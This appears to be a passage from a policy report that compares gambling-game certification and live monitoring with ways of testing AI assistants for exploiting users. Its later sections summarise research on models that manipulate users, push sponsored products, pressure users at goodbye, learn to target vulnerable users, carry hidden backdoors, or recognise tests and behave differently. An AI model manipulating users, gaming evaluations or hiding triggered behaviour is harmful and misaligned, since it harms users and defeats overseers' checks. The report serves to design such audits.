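| US Class II rule | Prizes in previous games | Past payouts | None |

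Read literally, the British definition covers only games that adapt to past payouts, such as a machine that pays badly for an hour after a jackpot, no matter who is playing. It would not cover a game that adapts to the player by giving worse odds to people from a certain postcode, since such a game may not use past payouts at all.

Other British rules would still prohibit the second game. The guidance on adaptive behaviour bans any automatic or manual intervention that changes the probabilities during play, and games must follow the rules and odds described to the customer. A secret set of odds for one postcode would contradict the odds published for everyone. The ban on tailoring therefore works partly because a slot game has published odds to depart from, which an AI assistant's recommendations lack.

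Ontario's wording comes closest to what an AI user would want, because it explicitly bars the player's style and history from influencing the result. It applies to the random source and its outputs, and a companion rule forbids the game from altering those outputs or making a second decision about them. Applied to a language model, these rules would support the honest-draw claim, because the provider could not choose among ten replies according to the user's profile. They would not stop a profile in the text the model reads from influencing the reply, since that changes the probabilities before the draw.

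### A draft rule about advice

The GLI-19 draft contains a rule that fits AI assistants better than any rule about odds. Some games of skill offer players advice, such as which cards to hold in poker. Under section 6.12.5, this advice "shall not adapt in a way that disadvantages the player" on the basis of earlier play, skill or "player attributes". Player attributes are verifiable facts about a player or group that can trigger a change in the game. The advice may vary in other ways if the game discloses this, but the ban on disadvantaging the player seems to apply even with disclosure. The expected return for a player who always follows the advice must also stay above the legal minimum, which is low at 75%.

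Other parts of the draft are more permissive. If the game clearly discloses it, a game of skill may become harder when it detects a skilled player, and computer-controlled opponents may use information about a player's behaviour. A system that uses player attributes must record when it used them, on what criteria, and what it changed, which can include the paytable. Gaming Laboratories International evidently expects some games to treat people differently, and relies on disclosure and records to control this.

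### Faults that the laboratories did not have to look for

On 1 October 2025 the Gambling Commission announced a £240,000 penalty for Petfre, the company behind betfred.com. According to the Commission's *£240,000 fine for Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited* (2025), some of its slot games did not show customers how much they had won or lost in the session, and some celebrated losses as wins. The rule against this, quoted in GamesHub's *Betfred Operator Fined £240,000 For Breach Of Slot Games Regulations*, forbids winning sounds and visual effects for any return that does not exceed the stake. If a player stakes £1 and gets 40p back, for example, the game must not play its winning music, because the player has lost 60p.

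The second case lasted much longer. Since 31 October 2021, at least 2.5 seconds have had to pass between the start of one slot game and the start of the next, because research had linked faster play to greater risk. The Gambling Commission's *Stakelogic BV Public Statement* (25 June 2026) describes how the games supplier Stakelogic broke this rule. From 28 to 30 May 2025, its game Tiger Temple 88 allowed a new spin after 1.97 seconds. Stakelogic corrected the fault and then reported it to the Commission. After the Commission asked questions, the company retested all its British games and found 15 more that were too fast, by between 0.001 and 0.675 seconds. The breaches ran from the day the rule took effect until 30 October 2025, by which time Stakelogic had disabled all its British games. The company paid £122,835 over the breaches.

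Stakelogic's staff had been timing the games with a manual stopwatch. Many of the games were too fast by 42 milliseconds or less, which is too little to measure reliably by hand. The larger errors let players lose money faster. Someone playing as fast as possible gets 1,440 spins an hour at 2.5 seconds a spin, and about 1,827 at 1.97 seconds. With £1 stakes and an RTP of 95.2%, the average loss rises from £69 to £88 an hour, even though the odds are the same.

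The British testing strategy requires outside testing of the random numbers, the mathematics and the code, but leaves the display of losses, the speed of play and the celebration of false wins to the company's own checks. It would therefore be unfair to say that the laboratories overlooked these faults. The strategy lists speed and false celebrations under the risk that products "exploit or encourage problem gambling behaviour". An AI certificate that covered the model's hash and its random numbers but left the provider to check for manipulation itself would repeat this arrangement.

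The two cases also suggest how to make part of the conduct claim testable. A tester with proper equipment can check a limit of 2.5 seconds or listen for winning music after a loss, whereas "do not exploit players" is too vague for a laboratory to test. The GLI-19 draft has a similarly specific rule that a game may not encourage players to chase their losses, raise their bets or carry on after they have indicated that they want to stop. An AI provider could adopt the part about stopping almost unchanged. A tester would tell the assistant that the conversation is over, or that the user has decided not to buy, and see whether it persists.

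### Bonuses, VIP schemes and marketing

Besides running games, a casino sends bonus offers, invites heavy spenders into VIP schemes with gifts and personal managers, and decides whom to email and when. If a well-timed offer brings someone back for 1,000 spins at £1 on the invented slot game, that person loses £48 on average, less the value of the bonus, but the game's certificate remains valid.

The GLI-19 draft from Gaming Laboratories International leaves most of this to auditors. Its summary of changes distinguishes technical requirements, which a laboratory can certify, from internal controls, which an auditor can examine. The controls require loyalty rewards to be equally available to everyone who qualifies. They prohibit operators from calling an offer "free" or "risk-free" if players have to risk their own money, and from sending marketing to players whose accounts are suspended. None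 of these rules prevents an operator from studying a customer's habits to find the offer that customer is least able to resist.

The English High Court ruled on such marketing in January 2025, in *RTM v Bonne Terre*. The claimant, an anonymous recovering gambling addict, sued two companies trading as Sky Betting and Gaming over how they had collected his data, profiled him and sent him personalised marketing. The companies argued that he had consented. Mrs Justice Collins Rice found that his consent did not meet the legal standard, partly because his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely, so the profiling and marketing were unlawful. The judgment rests on data protection law and one man's circumstances, and it is a first-instance ruling, so a Court of Appeal decision on the meaning of consent would take precedence.

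The case was about what the companies did with information about him, so he did not have to show that any game was rigged. Testing a random number generator would not have detected what they did. The case also raises a problem for AI providers that rely on a click as consent to memory and personalisation, because the users whom tailored answers could harm most may also be the least able to give meaningful consent.

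Operators have legitimate reasons to analyse the same data. The GLI-19 draft says they should look for signs of problem gambling, and in another case against Petfre the Gambling Commission found that the company had been too slow to contact some customers who showed such signs. A ban on profiling would remove this protection. The legitimacy of profiling depends on whether the operator uses a sign of distress to offer help or to time a bonus.

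The draft also bars operators from relying solely on automated decisions that significantly affect a player, for instance because they could influence the player's "circumstances, behavior, or choices", but only where the local regulator prohibits this. Where the regulator requires it, the privacy policy must explain any profiling, its expected consequences and how to contest a decision or ask for human review. These rules are weak because they add nothing where the regulator has not already acted, and because a decision does not count as solely automated if a person was meaningfully involved before it became final. An operator could argue that having an employee review the rules for a marketing campaign is enough. The phrase about influencing choices is still useful because it describes what a recommendation from an AI assistant does.

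### What a certified AI assistant could look like

Certifying a frozen version is the part of game certification that an AI provider could copy most easily. The provider could give a laboratory the weights, the system prompt, the sampling software and the programs that select memories and rank search results. The laboratory would hash all of them, and attested servers could prove to users' devices that they run the certified version. The web pages that the assistant reads change constantly, so the certificate would have to cover how the software chooses pages, not what they contain.

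Reading the code around the model would also help. A reviewer could follow a user's profile through the system, much as Ontario's reviewers follow a random number, and find the rule that sends high earners to expensive hotels. But this method doesn't work on the model itself. A laboratory can check all 1,000 combinations in the invented slot game, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens. Nobody can read the model's weights like a paytable either, so the laboratory would have to rely on tests of the model's behaviour.

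Defining a major change is harder for AI than for slot games, because so much can affect an answer. New weights would count, and so would a single new line in the system prompt. A faster version of the software that picks tokens would also count, by the logic of the British example about processor load, but a new colour for the chat window would not. A provider that changes its prompt every week could not wait for a full examination each time, so a workable scheme would probably borrow the rule for gambling platforms, under which the laboratory reruns a representative sample of its tests after every major change and repeats the full examination less often. Urgent safety fixes would need an exception that allows retesting soon after release, and the yearly audit would have to check that the provider used it only for such fixes.

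The written ban could follow the GLI-19 rule on advice by forbidding answers that adapt to anything the provider knows or infers about a user to that user's disadvantage. The traveller who uses a wheelchair could still get hotels with step-free access. The ban should not exempt disclosed tailoring, given how little the "Sponsored" label did in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. It should also cover what the user has just typed, or the model could keep using the traveller's fear of a bad night to sell the Castelo.

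"Disadvantages" is harder to judge for recommendations than for gambling games. A gambling laboratory can measure a disadvantage as a lower RTP, but two experts could disagree about whether the Castelo was a bad recommendation. Narrower bans, added to the general one, would be easier to enforce. For example, a provider could promise that its ranking program never receives advertisers' bids or estimates of a user's income, and a laboratory with the source code could check that. When a user complains, auditors could examine a log of every use of a personal attribute, like the one in the GLI-19 draft.

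The ban would have to cover more than the answers. Otherwise, the provider could comply in every conversation and still send the traveller a hotel offer at three in the morning, when it knows from its records that the traveller is usually awake.

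## Testing whether an AI model exploits its users

A tester has to decide what counts as exploitation before measuring anything. A laboratory that tests a slot game can compare the results with a paytable, but nobody has such a table for hotel advice. If an assistant recommends the Castelo hotel to 30% of the people who ask about Lisbon, the tester can't tell from that figure alone whether 30% is too high.

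### Three working definitions

A tester can look for manipulative cues in a model's answers or study how the answers affect the people who read them. Google DeepMind did both with its Gemini 3 Pro model in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers counted replies that contained any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. They also ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement with a model that was secretly arguing for one side, or read cards that favored the same side. Afterwards they could back their opinion with small sums from their bonus.

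In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue when the researchers told it to use them. When they gave it only a secret goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8% did. Both versions changed more opinions than the cards, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two. A laboratory that only counted cues would still have rated the first version more than three times as manipulative as the second.

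Measuring a model's effects on people isn't enough to show manipulation, because honest arguments also change minds. Experimenters can't ethically expose participants to serious harm, so they can only study low-stakes situations.

Under a third definition, the model exploits a weakness if someone who has it gets worse advice than someone who is otherwise the same. This definition is closest to exploitative personalisation, and it uses a comparison group in place of the missing table of odds.

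| Definition | What the tester measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Share of replies with manipulative cues | Calm, factual advice that favours a sponsor |
| Harm | Choices or losses, compared with a control group | Serious harm, which experiments can't risk |
| Unequal treatment | Difference between answers to matched users | A model that exploits everyone alike |

A laboratory has to test its model in the countries where its users live, whichever definition it chooses. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of the 24 comparisons by Akbulut and colleagues.

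### How much personal information adds

Secret tailoring matters more if it makes a model more persuasive, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how much it does. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), the preprint of an earlier study led by Salvi, 820 people debated another person or GPT-4, and some opponents had personal information about them. The odds that people agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81.7% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a human. If a human would have persuaded half of people, GPT-4 with this information would have persuaded about 64% (confidence interval 56% to 72%). Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by only 21.3%, which could have been chance.

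*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found a much smaller effect. In experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models argued with British adults about 707 political issues. Participants gave their opinions on a 100-point scale before and after. Giving the model information about the person moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions 2.29 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive.

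The researchers also generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.32 points for two openly available models, but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. It is the same method as drawing ten replies and delivering the one that names the Castelo, and in this study it increased persuasion more than personal information did.

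Hackenburg and colleagues' result is the better guide to personalisation because they compared models with and without the information and had far more participants. It still doesn't settle the question of exploitation, because their models knew people's political views and demographic details but not their debts or fears, and an average over thousands of people can hide a large effect on a few. The result also means that a provider could prove the full-input claim and leave most of its model's persuasive power intact. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so fact-checking answers would catch some of the problem.

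### Models that learned to single people out

A provider could create an exploitative model without intending to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win the kind of approval users give with a thumbs-up button (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Other language models played the users. In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging those urges.

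Even when only 2% of users gave such rewards, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else proper advice. A tester who picked 100 users at random would have a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of picking no susceptible users, and the average over all 100 would look good even if the sample included some. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour.

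The experiment made targeting easy, because the background descriptions hinted that a user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. But training on user approval soon appeared to cause problems in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed, and that its checks before release had not included a specific test for flattery. The model flattered users in general and the public noticed quickly, but flattery aimed at one user in 50 might have lasted much longer.

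Later audits have found differences between groups of users that are harder to interpret. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave help-seeking users advice 19 percentage points less often if they had a strong bond with the chatbot, and responded to strongly bonded users with personal warmth 10 points more often. The companion app Replika, by contrast, gave strongly attached users more advice about outside troubles. Some of these groups were small, and the researchers treat the differences as exploratory. Warmth may be what a lonely person needs, or it may keep them talking when they need practical help, so a difference in treatment does not prove exploitation, but it is a reason to read the conversations.

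### Pressure when users say goodbye

In some situations, the right behaviour is obvious enough to test directly. For example, a chatbot should let users leave when they say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how six companion apps, which offer friendship or emotional support, respond to a goodbye. They had GPT-4o hold short conversations with each app, said goodbye 200 times per app and sorted the responses by hand. Five apps pressured the user to stay in 374 of 1,000 responses, using tactics such as guilt or hints of something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

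The researchers then tested the effect of such messages on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. After a neutral farewell, participants stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. After "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 more messages. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the longer conversations. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative farewell, and in about three quarters of them the participant had repeated that they wanted to leave.

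This is close to the gambling rule against urging people to continue after they have indicated that they want to stop. A laboratory could run the farewell test on any assistant in an afternoon, and Flourish shows that a provider can pass it. If an assistant has no failures in 200 attempts, its true failure rate is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. But the test covers only one kind of pressure, and an assistant that passes may still give people bad advice.

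### Advice with a sponsor behind it

Researchers can test a model's advice by offering it two products that differ mainly in price, so that the cheaper one is clearly the right recommendation. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with flights. They told each model in the system prompt that certain airlines paid commission, and 18 of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The models recommended it to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor.

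Is it exploitation to send richer people to the expensive flight more often? Wu and colleagues measure the user's loss as the difference in price divided by the user's wealth. If the flights cost $1,300 and $600, choosing the sponsored one costs a user with $2,000 35% of their money and a user with $200,000 only 0.35%. The researchers then model the probability of a sponsored recommendation as

P = σ(α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁)

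where c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of the other one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. α is the model's basic tendency to favour the sponsor, β its sensitivity to the user's loss and γ its sensitivity to the company's gain. Most models responded to the user's loss, and their response to the commission was less consistent. On this evidence, they partly spared people who could least afford the flight. The rich still got worse advice than they would have without a sponsor.

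When users asked to book a cheaper, unsponsored flight, every model tested sometimes brought up a more expensive, sponsored one. In about 65% of these cases, the model did not reveal the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues found no false statement about either flight, so checking the answers for lies would not have detected the undisclosed promotion.

The results were worse when the sponsor's product was harmful. In a replication, *Just Ask for a Table* told models to promote payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest, and had a user in financial distress ask for help. The two OpenAI models tested promoted the lenders in all 200 of their answers, and ten open models did so in 958 out of 1,000.

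The researchers wrote the sponsor's instructions in all these experiments, so the results show how readily models follow such instructions, not whether any provider uses them. The wording of the test also made a large difference. When users first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open models recommended the sponsored flight 1% of the time instead of 46.9%. A laboratory that tested models only with such careful requests would therefore give a good mark to a model that misleads other users.

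Users' complaints can't replace such tests. In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 22.3% of the people the chatbot pushed towards promoted books reported noticing any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, 40.7% of participants still chose a promoted book, but only 14.6% reported noticing any bias.

### A test with matched profiles

A similar experiment could test for exploitation in this report's first example, the traveller who sleeps badly. The tester creates pairs of users who are identical except for one line. One has mentioned sleeping badly before important days, and the other has mentioned something neutral of the same length, such as a liking for old trams. Both ask the same question about hotels in Lisbon many times, using new accounts.

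The tester has to put the user's weakness where the assistant would normally find it, which may be in stored memory. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested harmful requests written to fit a user's personal history. Without stored memory, models handled these requests about as well as ordinary harmful ones, but with it they became more likely to comply. A test on accounts with no history would have missed this increase.

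Each group of users also has to ask identical questions. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) compared simulated users who had mental health problems with healthy controls and found significantly more worrying chatbot behaviour towards the first group. The type of request also made a large difference, so if one group asks for help with riskier things, part of the gap may come from the questions rather than from how the chatbot treats its users.

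Even with identical questions, some differences are legitimate, since a good adviser would suggest quieter hotels to a poor sleeper. To separate help from exploitation, the tester can run every pair twice, once with the Castelo as an advertiser and once without. *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a study of business advice from AI models, uses a related comparison that changes who benefits from a recommendation. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

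| Share of answers recommending the Castelo | Castelo advertises | No advertiser | Effect of advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| User sleeps badly | 34% | 22% | 12 points |
| User likes old trams | 23% | 20% | 3 points |

The two-point gap without an advertiser may be honest advice. The advertising breaks the promise of answer independence for both users, but its effect is four times as large on the poor sleeper. The difference between the two effects, nine points, measures the exploitation. With 1,000 answers in each of the four cells, the margin of error is about 5.3 points, so a nine-point difference is unlikely to be chance. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 28,000 answers per cell. Software can count hotel names in that many answers cheaply, but the provider has to switch the advertiser off for the test.

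Human assessors have to judge subtler manipulation, such as whether an answer plays on a fear. They should not know which user profile or version of the system an answer came from, because people who expect manipulation tend to find it. An answer that mentions that the user sleeps badly reveals the profile. The tester can remove such phrases before scoring, or tell the assessors about the user and hide only whether the hotel was advertising. The second method is better for judging whether the advice suits the user.

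Laboratories may also use a language model as the judge, which can badly distort the results. When *Just Ask for a Table* repeated Wu and colleagues' experiment, it gave the judge too little room to finish its reasoning. The judge returned no verdicts, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of roughly 65%. In another case, the judge saw the word "sponsoring" in the tested model's private reasoning and concluded that the model had told the user about the sponsorship. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, against about 96% in the original study. A written description of the method would not have revealed either mistake, so a laboratory should publish its code, prompts and raw answers.

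### Hidden behaviour that no test will find

A matched test works if the tester happens to try the weakness that the model exploits. A provider that wanted to deceive the laboratory could instead plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide a backdoor that no black-box test will find in a realistic amount of computing time. The paper also proves that, for certain training methods, even an examiner with the complete model and its training data can't detect the backdoor.

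The proofs concern models that sort inputs into categories, and the stronger one covers only particular ways of training them. Later work has narrowed the threat somewhat. In 2025, Goldwasser and other colleagues published a method that, for some kinds of task, removes backdoors without first detecting them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through corrupted training data are not cryptographic, so the impossibility result need not apply to them. Neither paper lets a laboratory certify that a large language model has no backdoor.

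The other proofs in this report protect against secret cryptographic triggers better than further testing would. A traveller won't type such a trigger by accident, so the provider must insert it into the input, for example through a memory note or a retrieved page. If the laboratory has read the code that assembles the input, and attested servers run exactly that code, the provider has few ways left to target one person with a trigger. An advertiser working with the provider could still hide one in its own web page.

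This defence fails when a user's weakness is itself the trigger, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, because the user supplies the trigger by describing their life. But this behaviour lacks the cryptographic protection of Goldwasser's backdoors, so a tester who tries the right profile can find it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has found that its newer models can often detect tests and may adapt their answers.

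A tester can't assume that a model believes an invented traveller is real, particularly when the same traveller asks 28,000 times with small variations. A question about hotels does look more ordinary than the typical safety test, which might give an AI agent a chance to break rules. And even if the model recognises the test, it may not behave differently because of it.

Laboratories can use real conversations to keep the model from recognizing a test. If users donate conversations and the memory notes that went with them, the laboratory can submit exactly the same text to the certified version of the model and generate as many answers as it needs. The model then has nothing to distinguish the test from the original. Changing one line of the text to make a matched pair reintroduces a small risk of recognition. Donors may also not resemble the people a model would exploit, though a laboratory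 could reduce this problem by recruiting donors through debt advisers or sleep clinics.

### Looking inside the model

Access to the weights can help testers decide where to look. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed. The training data contained important clues, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of the weights, but it supports giving laboratories more than chat access. The model was also known to have a hidden objective, and finding nothing in a model that might not have one would be much weaker evidence.

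Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an examiner can read that too. One model in *Loyalty Capture* had to advise on whether to stop a research programme. In its reasoning, it calculated that the saving from stopping would lift the company's income above the target for the chief executive's $250,000 bonus, then noted that its assessment had to be objective. A laboratory would want to investigate advice that followed such a calculation, although *Loyalty Capture* cautions that written reasoning doesn't establish what happened inside the model.

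Training can also distort a model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues found that their models' reasoning came to justify whatever behaviour earned approval, so an examiner might read a sincere-sounding argument for why a user should take drugs. More generally, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from pre-release tests at the British government's AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. At present, inspection can turn up suspicious behaviour for a laboratory to test, but it can't rule out such behaviour.

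### What a certificate could state

A laboratory that had run the matched test could write something like this:

"We tested the version with this hash on 200 questions about hotels, loans and health products. We are 95% confident that advertising raised the share of answers recommending the advertiser by less than one percentage point, and that the increase was at most one point larger for users who slept badly, were in debt or had recently lost a relative. The assistant did not pressure the user after any of 1,000 farewells. Our code, questions and answers are public."

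This test would be far more informative than a promise not to manipulate users, and it would support the claim about the model's conduct for the weaknesses and topics on the list. It would not cover a gambler or a teenager with an eating disorder. The average could also hide a strong effect on one type of question, so the laboratory should report each combination of weakness and question separately. With three weaknesses and 200 questions there are 600 combinations, and at a 5% false-alarm rate about 30 would look suspicious by chance. The laboratory would have to repeat those tests before accusing anyone.

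The absolute limit on advertising matters as much as the comparison between users, because the matched test would show no difference if a model recommended a payday lender to every user, rich or poor.

A bad result is stronger evidence than a good one. If advertising moves poor sleepers by nine points more than other people, and a second laboratory gets the same result, the provider has broken its promise, whatever it intended. A good result shows only that the model behaved well on the questions the laboratory asked, and it may no longer hold once the model changes. Wu and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight about 71% of the time. *Just Ask for a Table* measured 45% for a model of the same name a short time later, probably because OpenAI had updated it in between. An update could just as easily raise the rate, and users would still see the same model name.

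## Statistical evidence from live results

Before release, testers have to guess which weaknesses a model might exploit. Live results come from the people a dishonest provider would target, so they can contain evidence of harm that testers did not think to look for. In 2007 and 2008, online poker players used results from live games to expose insiders at two sites, Absolute Poker and UltimateBet, who could see everyone else's cards.

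### How poker players caught the insiders

In Texas hold 'em poker, each player gets two private "hole cards" and decides over several rounds of betting whether to stay in or fold. A player who can see the others' hole cards will beat almost anyone.

*Cheating plagues online gambling sites* (2008), a Washington Post investigation carried by HeraldNet, reports that the poker professional Todd Witteles lost $15,000 at Absolute Poker in August 2007 to a newcomer who seemed to play badly. A few weeks later, a player called Potripper won $428,520 in a tournament there. The runner-up, Marco Johnson, asked the site for his hand history, which poker sites routinely provide. The site sent him a 65,000-line spreadsheet. According to The Register's *Absolute Poker probed for insider cheating*, it included every player's hole cards and the IP addresses of people who had watched the tables.

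Anyone could watch a table at Absolute Poker, but spectators were not supposed to see hole cards. Schneier's *Cheating in Online Poker* quotes an account of what players found in the file. Potripper folded the first two hands. Then an observer joined the table, and for the next 20 minutes Potripper never folded in the first round of betting. He finally did so when an opponent held a pair of kings. The players traced the observer to the servers that hosted Absolute Poker. The quoted writer suspected that someone at the company had sent Johnson the file on purpose.

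In CBS News' *How Online Gamblers Unmasked Cheaters* (2008), the security expert Michael Josem put the cheater's win rate at about 15 standard deviations above the mean. He compared this to winning a one-in-a-million jackpot six times in a row. It would be even rarer if poker winnings followed a bell curve, but they don't that far from the mean.

In January 2008, players raised similar suspicions about an UltimateBet account called NioNio, which had won $300,000 in 3,000 hands. According to a report reproduced by Marcus (2008), that result was ten standard deviations above the mean of 870 accounts.

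Extreme results must be interpreted carefully because people notice only the luckiest players. Card Player, a poker magazine, recommends asking how many other players could have had the same streak without anyone mentioning it. CBS News put the number of online players at half a million. By luck alone, about 16 of them would finish more than four standard deviations above the mean, but none would finish ten above it.

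The win rates showed that something was wrong, and Serge Ravitch, a lawyer turned poker professional, found the cause by reviewing the betting decisions in thousands of hands. A suspect account bet everything when its opponent was bluffing and folded when the opponent had a good hand, so its decisions depended on cards it should not have known. An auditor with an AI provider's logs could look for the same kind of pattern by checking whether the AI's answers vary with user information that should not affect them.

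### Why the licences did not protect players

Both sites had licences from the Kahnawake Gaming Commission, the regulator of a Mohawk territory near Montreal. The sites' owner, a former grand chief, had helped set up the licensing agency. In 2006 Absolute Poker told players on its *Integrity* page that an outside company had certified its random number generator, that staff and software monitored play for cheating around the clock, and that no other computer at the table could see their cards. The certificate may well have been accurate. The insiders did not need to rig the shuffle, so neither a test of the generator nor a provably fair deal would have exposed them.

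Players complained to the managers and the regulator without success, and Absolute Poker said publicly that its software had no account that could see hole cards. In October 2007 it admitted a security breach and began refunding $1.6 million. The regulator found that the cheating had lasted about six weeks under seven usernames. Card Player's *KGC Fines Absolute Poker $500,000 for Security Breach* reports that the regulator also found that the company had deleted some game logs and had not reported the breach within 24 hours. The regulator fined the company $500,000 and ordered two years of random audits at the company's expense. It found no evidence that the cheating was meant to benefit the company.

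The UltimateBet case was much larger. Card Player's *Owner of UltimateBet Confirms Security Breach* (2008) reproduces a company statement saying that the cheating began in March 2006 and involved six accounts with 18 usernames. The regulator later found that it began in June 2003 and involved 23 accounts with 117 usernames, according to Card Player's *Kahnawake Issues Final Report on Online Poker Scandal*. The regulator held Russ Hamilton, a former world champion, primarily responsible; his lawyer had earlier denied the allegations. The owner paid a $1.5 million fine and refunded more than $22 million, and UltimateBet kept its licence.

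Gaming Intelligence reported that the cheaters had seen the cards through an account named AuditMonster2. The owner said that the code that made this possible belonged to an old system for auditing the games. UltimateBet also admitted that it had examined the cheaters' accounts less closely than others because they had VIP status.

Changing usernames helped too. A record ten standard deviations above the mean, split evenly among 18 names, puts each name only 10/√18 ≈ 2.4 standard deviations above it, which is unremarkable among thousands of players.

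The players had their own records. Ravitch spent about ten hours a week studying hand histories he had collected, which Absolute Poker could not delete. Users of an AI assistant can keep their chats too, but a chat doesn't show the hidden note or the nine replies that the provider discarded. Johnson's ordinary hand history would not have shown the observer either.

The cheaters were also careless. Ravitch thought nobody would have suspected Potripper if he had lost a few hands. An AI provider that wanted to influence its users could be far more patient, since it would profit from small changes to millions of answers.

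### Live monitoring of slot games

British gambling companies have to monitor their games' results continuously. The Gambling Commission expects them to calculate each game's actual return to player (RTP), which is the winnings paid divided by the stakes taken, and compare it with the advertised RTP. They must look for overpayments as well as underpayments. One measurement a month isn't enough for a popular game, so the Commission suggests an automatic daily check of the previous 30 days, with an alert when the result falls outside a set tolerance.

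The tolerance depends on the game's volatility. If the payout of one spin has a standard deviation of σ stakes, the measured RTP after n spins will usually lie within

1.96σ/√n

of the true value. For a game with σ = 5, that is about 9.8 percentage points after 10,000 spins and one point after a million. A game with an RTP of 95% could therefore pay back 87% over its first 10,000 spins without anything being wrong.

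The Commission warns that monitoring must not be "so aggregated that it hides errors at a lower level", and gives the example of a fault that affects only the mobile version. Suppose the game has four million spins in a month, 5% of them on phones, and the fault cuts the mobile RTP from 95% to 85%. The overall RTP falls by half a point, or two standard errors, which a company might dismiss as chance. The RTP for the 200,000 mobile spins alone is about nine standard errors too low.

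Companies must also investigate complaints properly. The Commission says it isn't enough to tell a customer that the game passed its tests, because "errors can evade testing". When one supplier provides a game to many casinos, the supplier would normally do the monitoring, since it has all of their transactions. This means the supplier is checking itself, so an approved test house assesses the monitoring every year.

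### How much data it takes

Suppose the RTP of the same game falls from 95% to 93%. The company wants an 80% chance of noticing, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of spins it needs is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/δ)² = (2.80 × 5/0.02)² ≈ 490,000

where δ is the size of the fall, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. A company with a popular game might collect that many in a day. A single player at the fastest legal speed, 1,440 spins an hour, would need 340 hours and would lose about £34,000 at £1 a spin.

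At that rate, a company that checked 300 games every day would get about 15 false alarms daily. Cutting the rate to 0.1% raises the number of spins needed to almost 1.1 million.

The same calculation works for an AI assistant if testers count how often it names a sponsor. Suppose it does so in 5% of normal answers, but in 15% of answers to a targeted 1% of users. The overall rate is

0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 15% = 5.1%

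Detecting the increase from 5% to 5.1% takes about 370,000 answers. Even that many might not show whether the provider is manipulating users, because a trade fair in Lisbon or a small update to the model could easily move the rate by 0.1 percentage points.

Testing the targeted group directly takes about 53 answers. If the tester raises the alarm when at least six of the 53 name the sponsor, the chance of catching the targeting is about 83% and the chance of a false alarm just under 5%.

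The tester doesn't know in advance which group the provider has targeted. Checking 100 groups while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% requires a stricter standard for each group, but each then needs only about 112 answers.

| What the tester measures | Normal | Altered | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTP of a slot game | 95% | 93% | 490,000 spins |
| Sponsor's share among all users | 5% | 5.1% | 370,000 answers |
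| Sponsor's share in the targeted group | 5% | 15% | 53 answers |
| Sponsor's share in each of 100 groups | 5% | 15% in one group | 11,200 answers in total |

Dividing the users into 100 groups and testing each group therefore takes about a thirtieth of the data needed to test the overall average. The saving disappears if none of the groups matches the users the provider targets. A tester who divides users by age and country could miss a provider that targets people who sleep badly, because every age group would contain a few of them.

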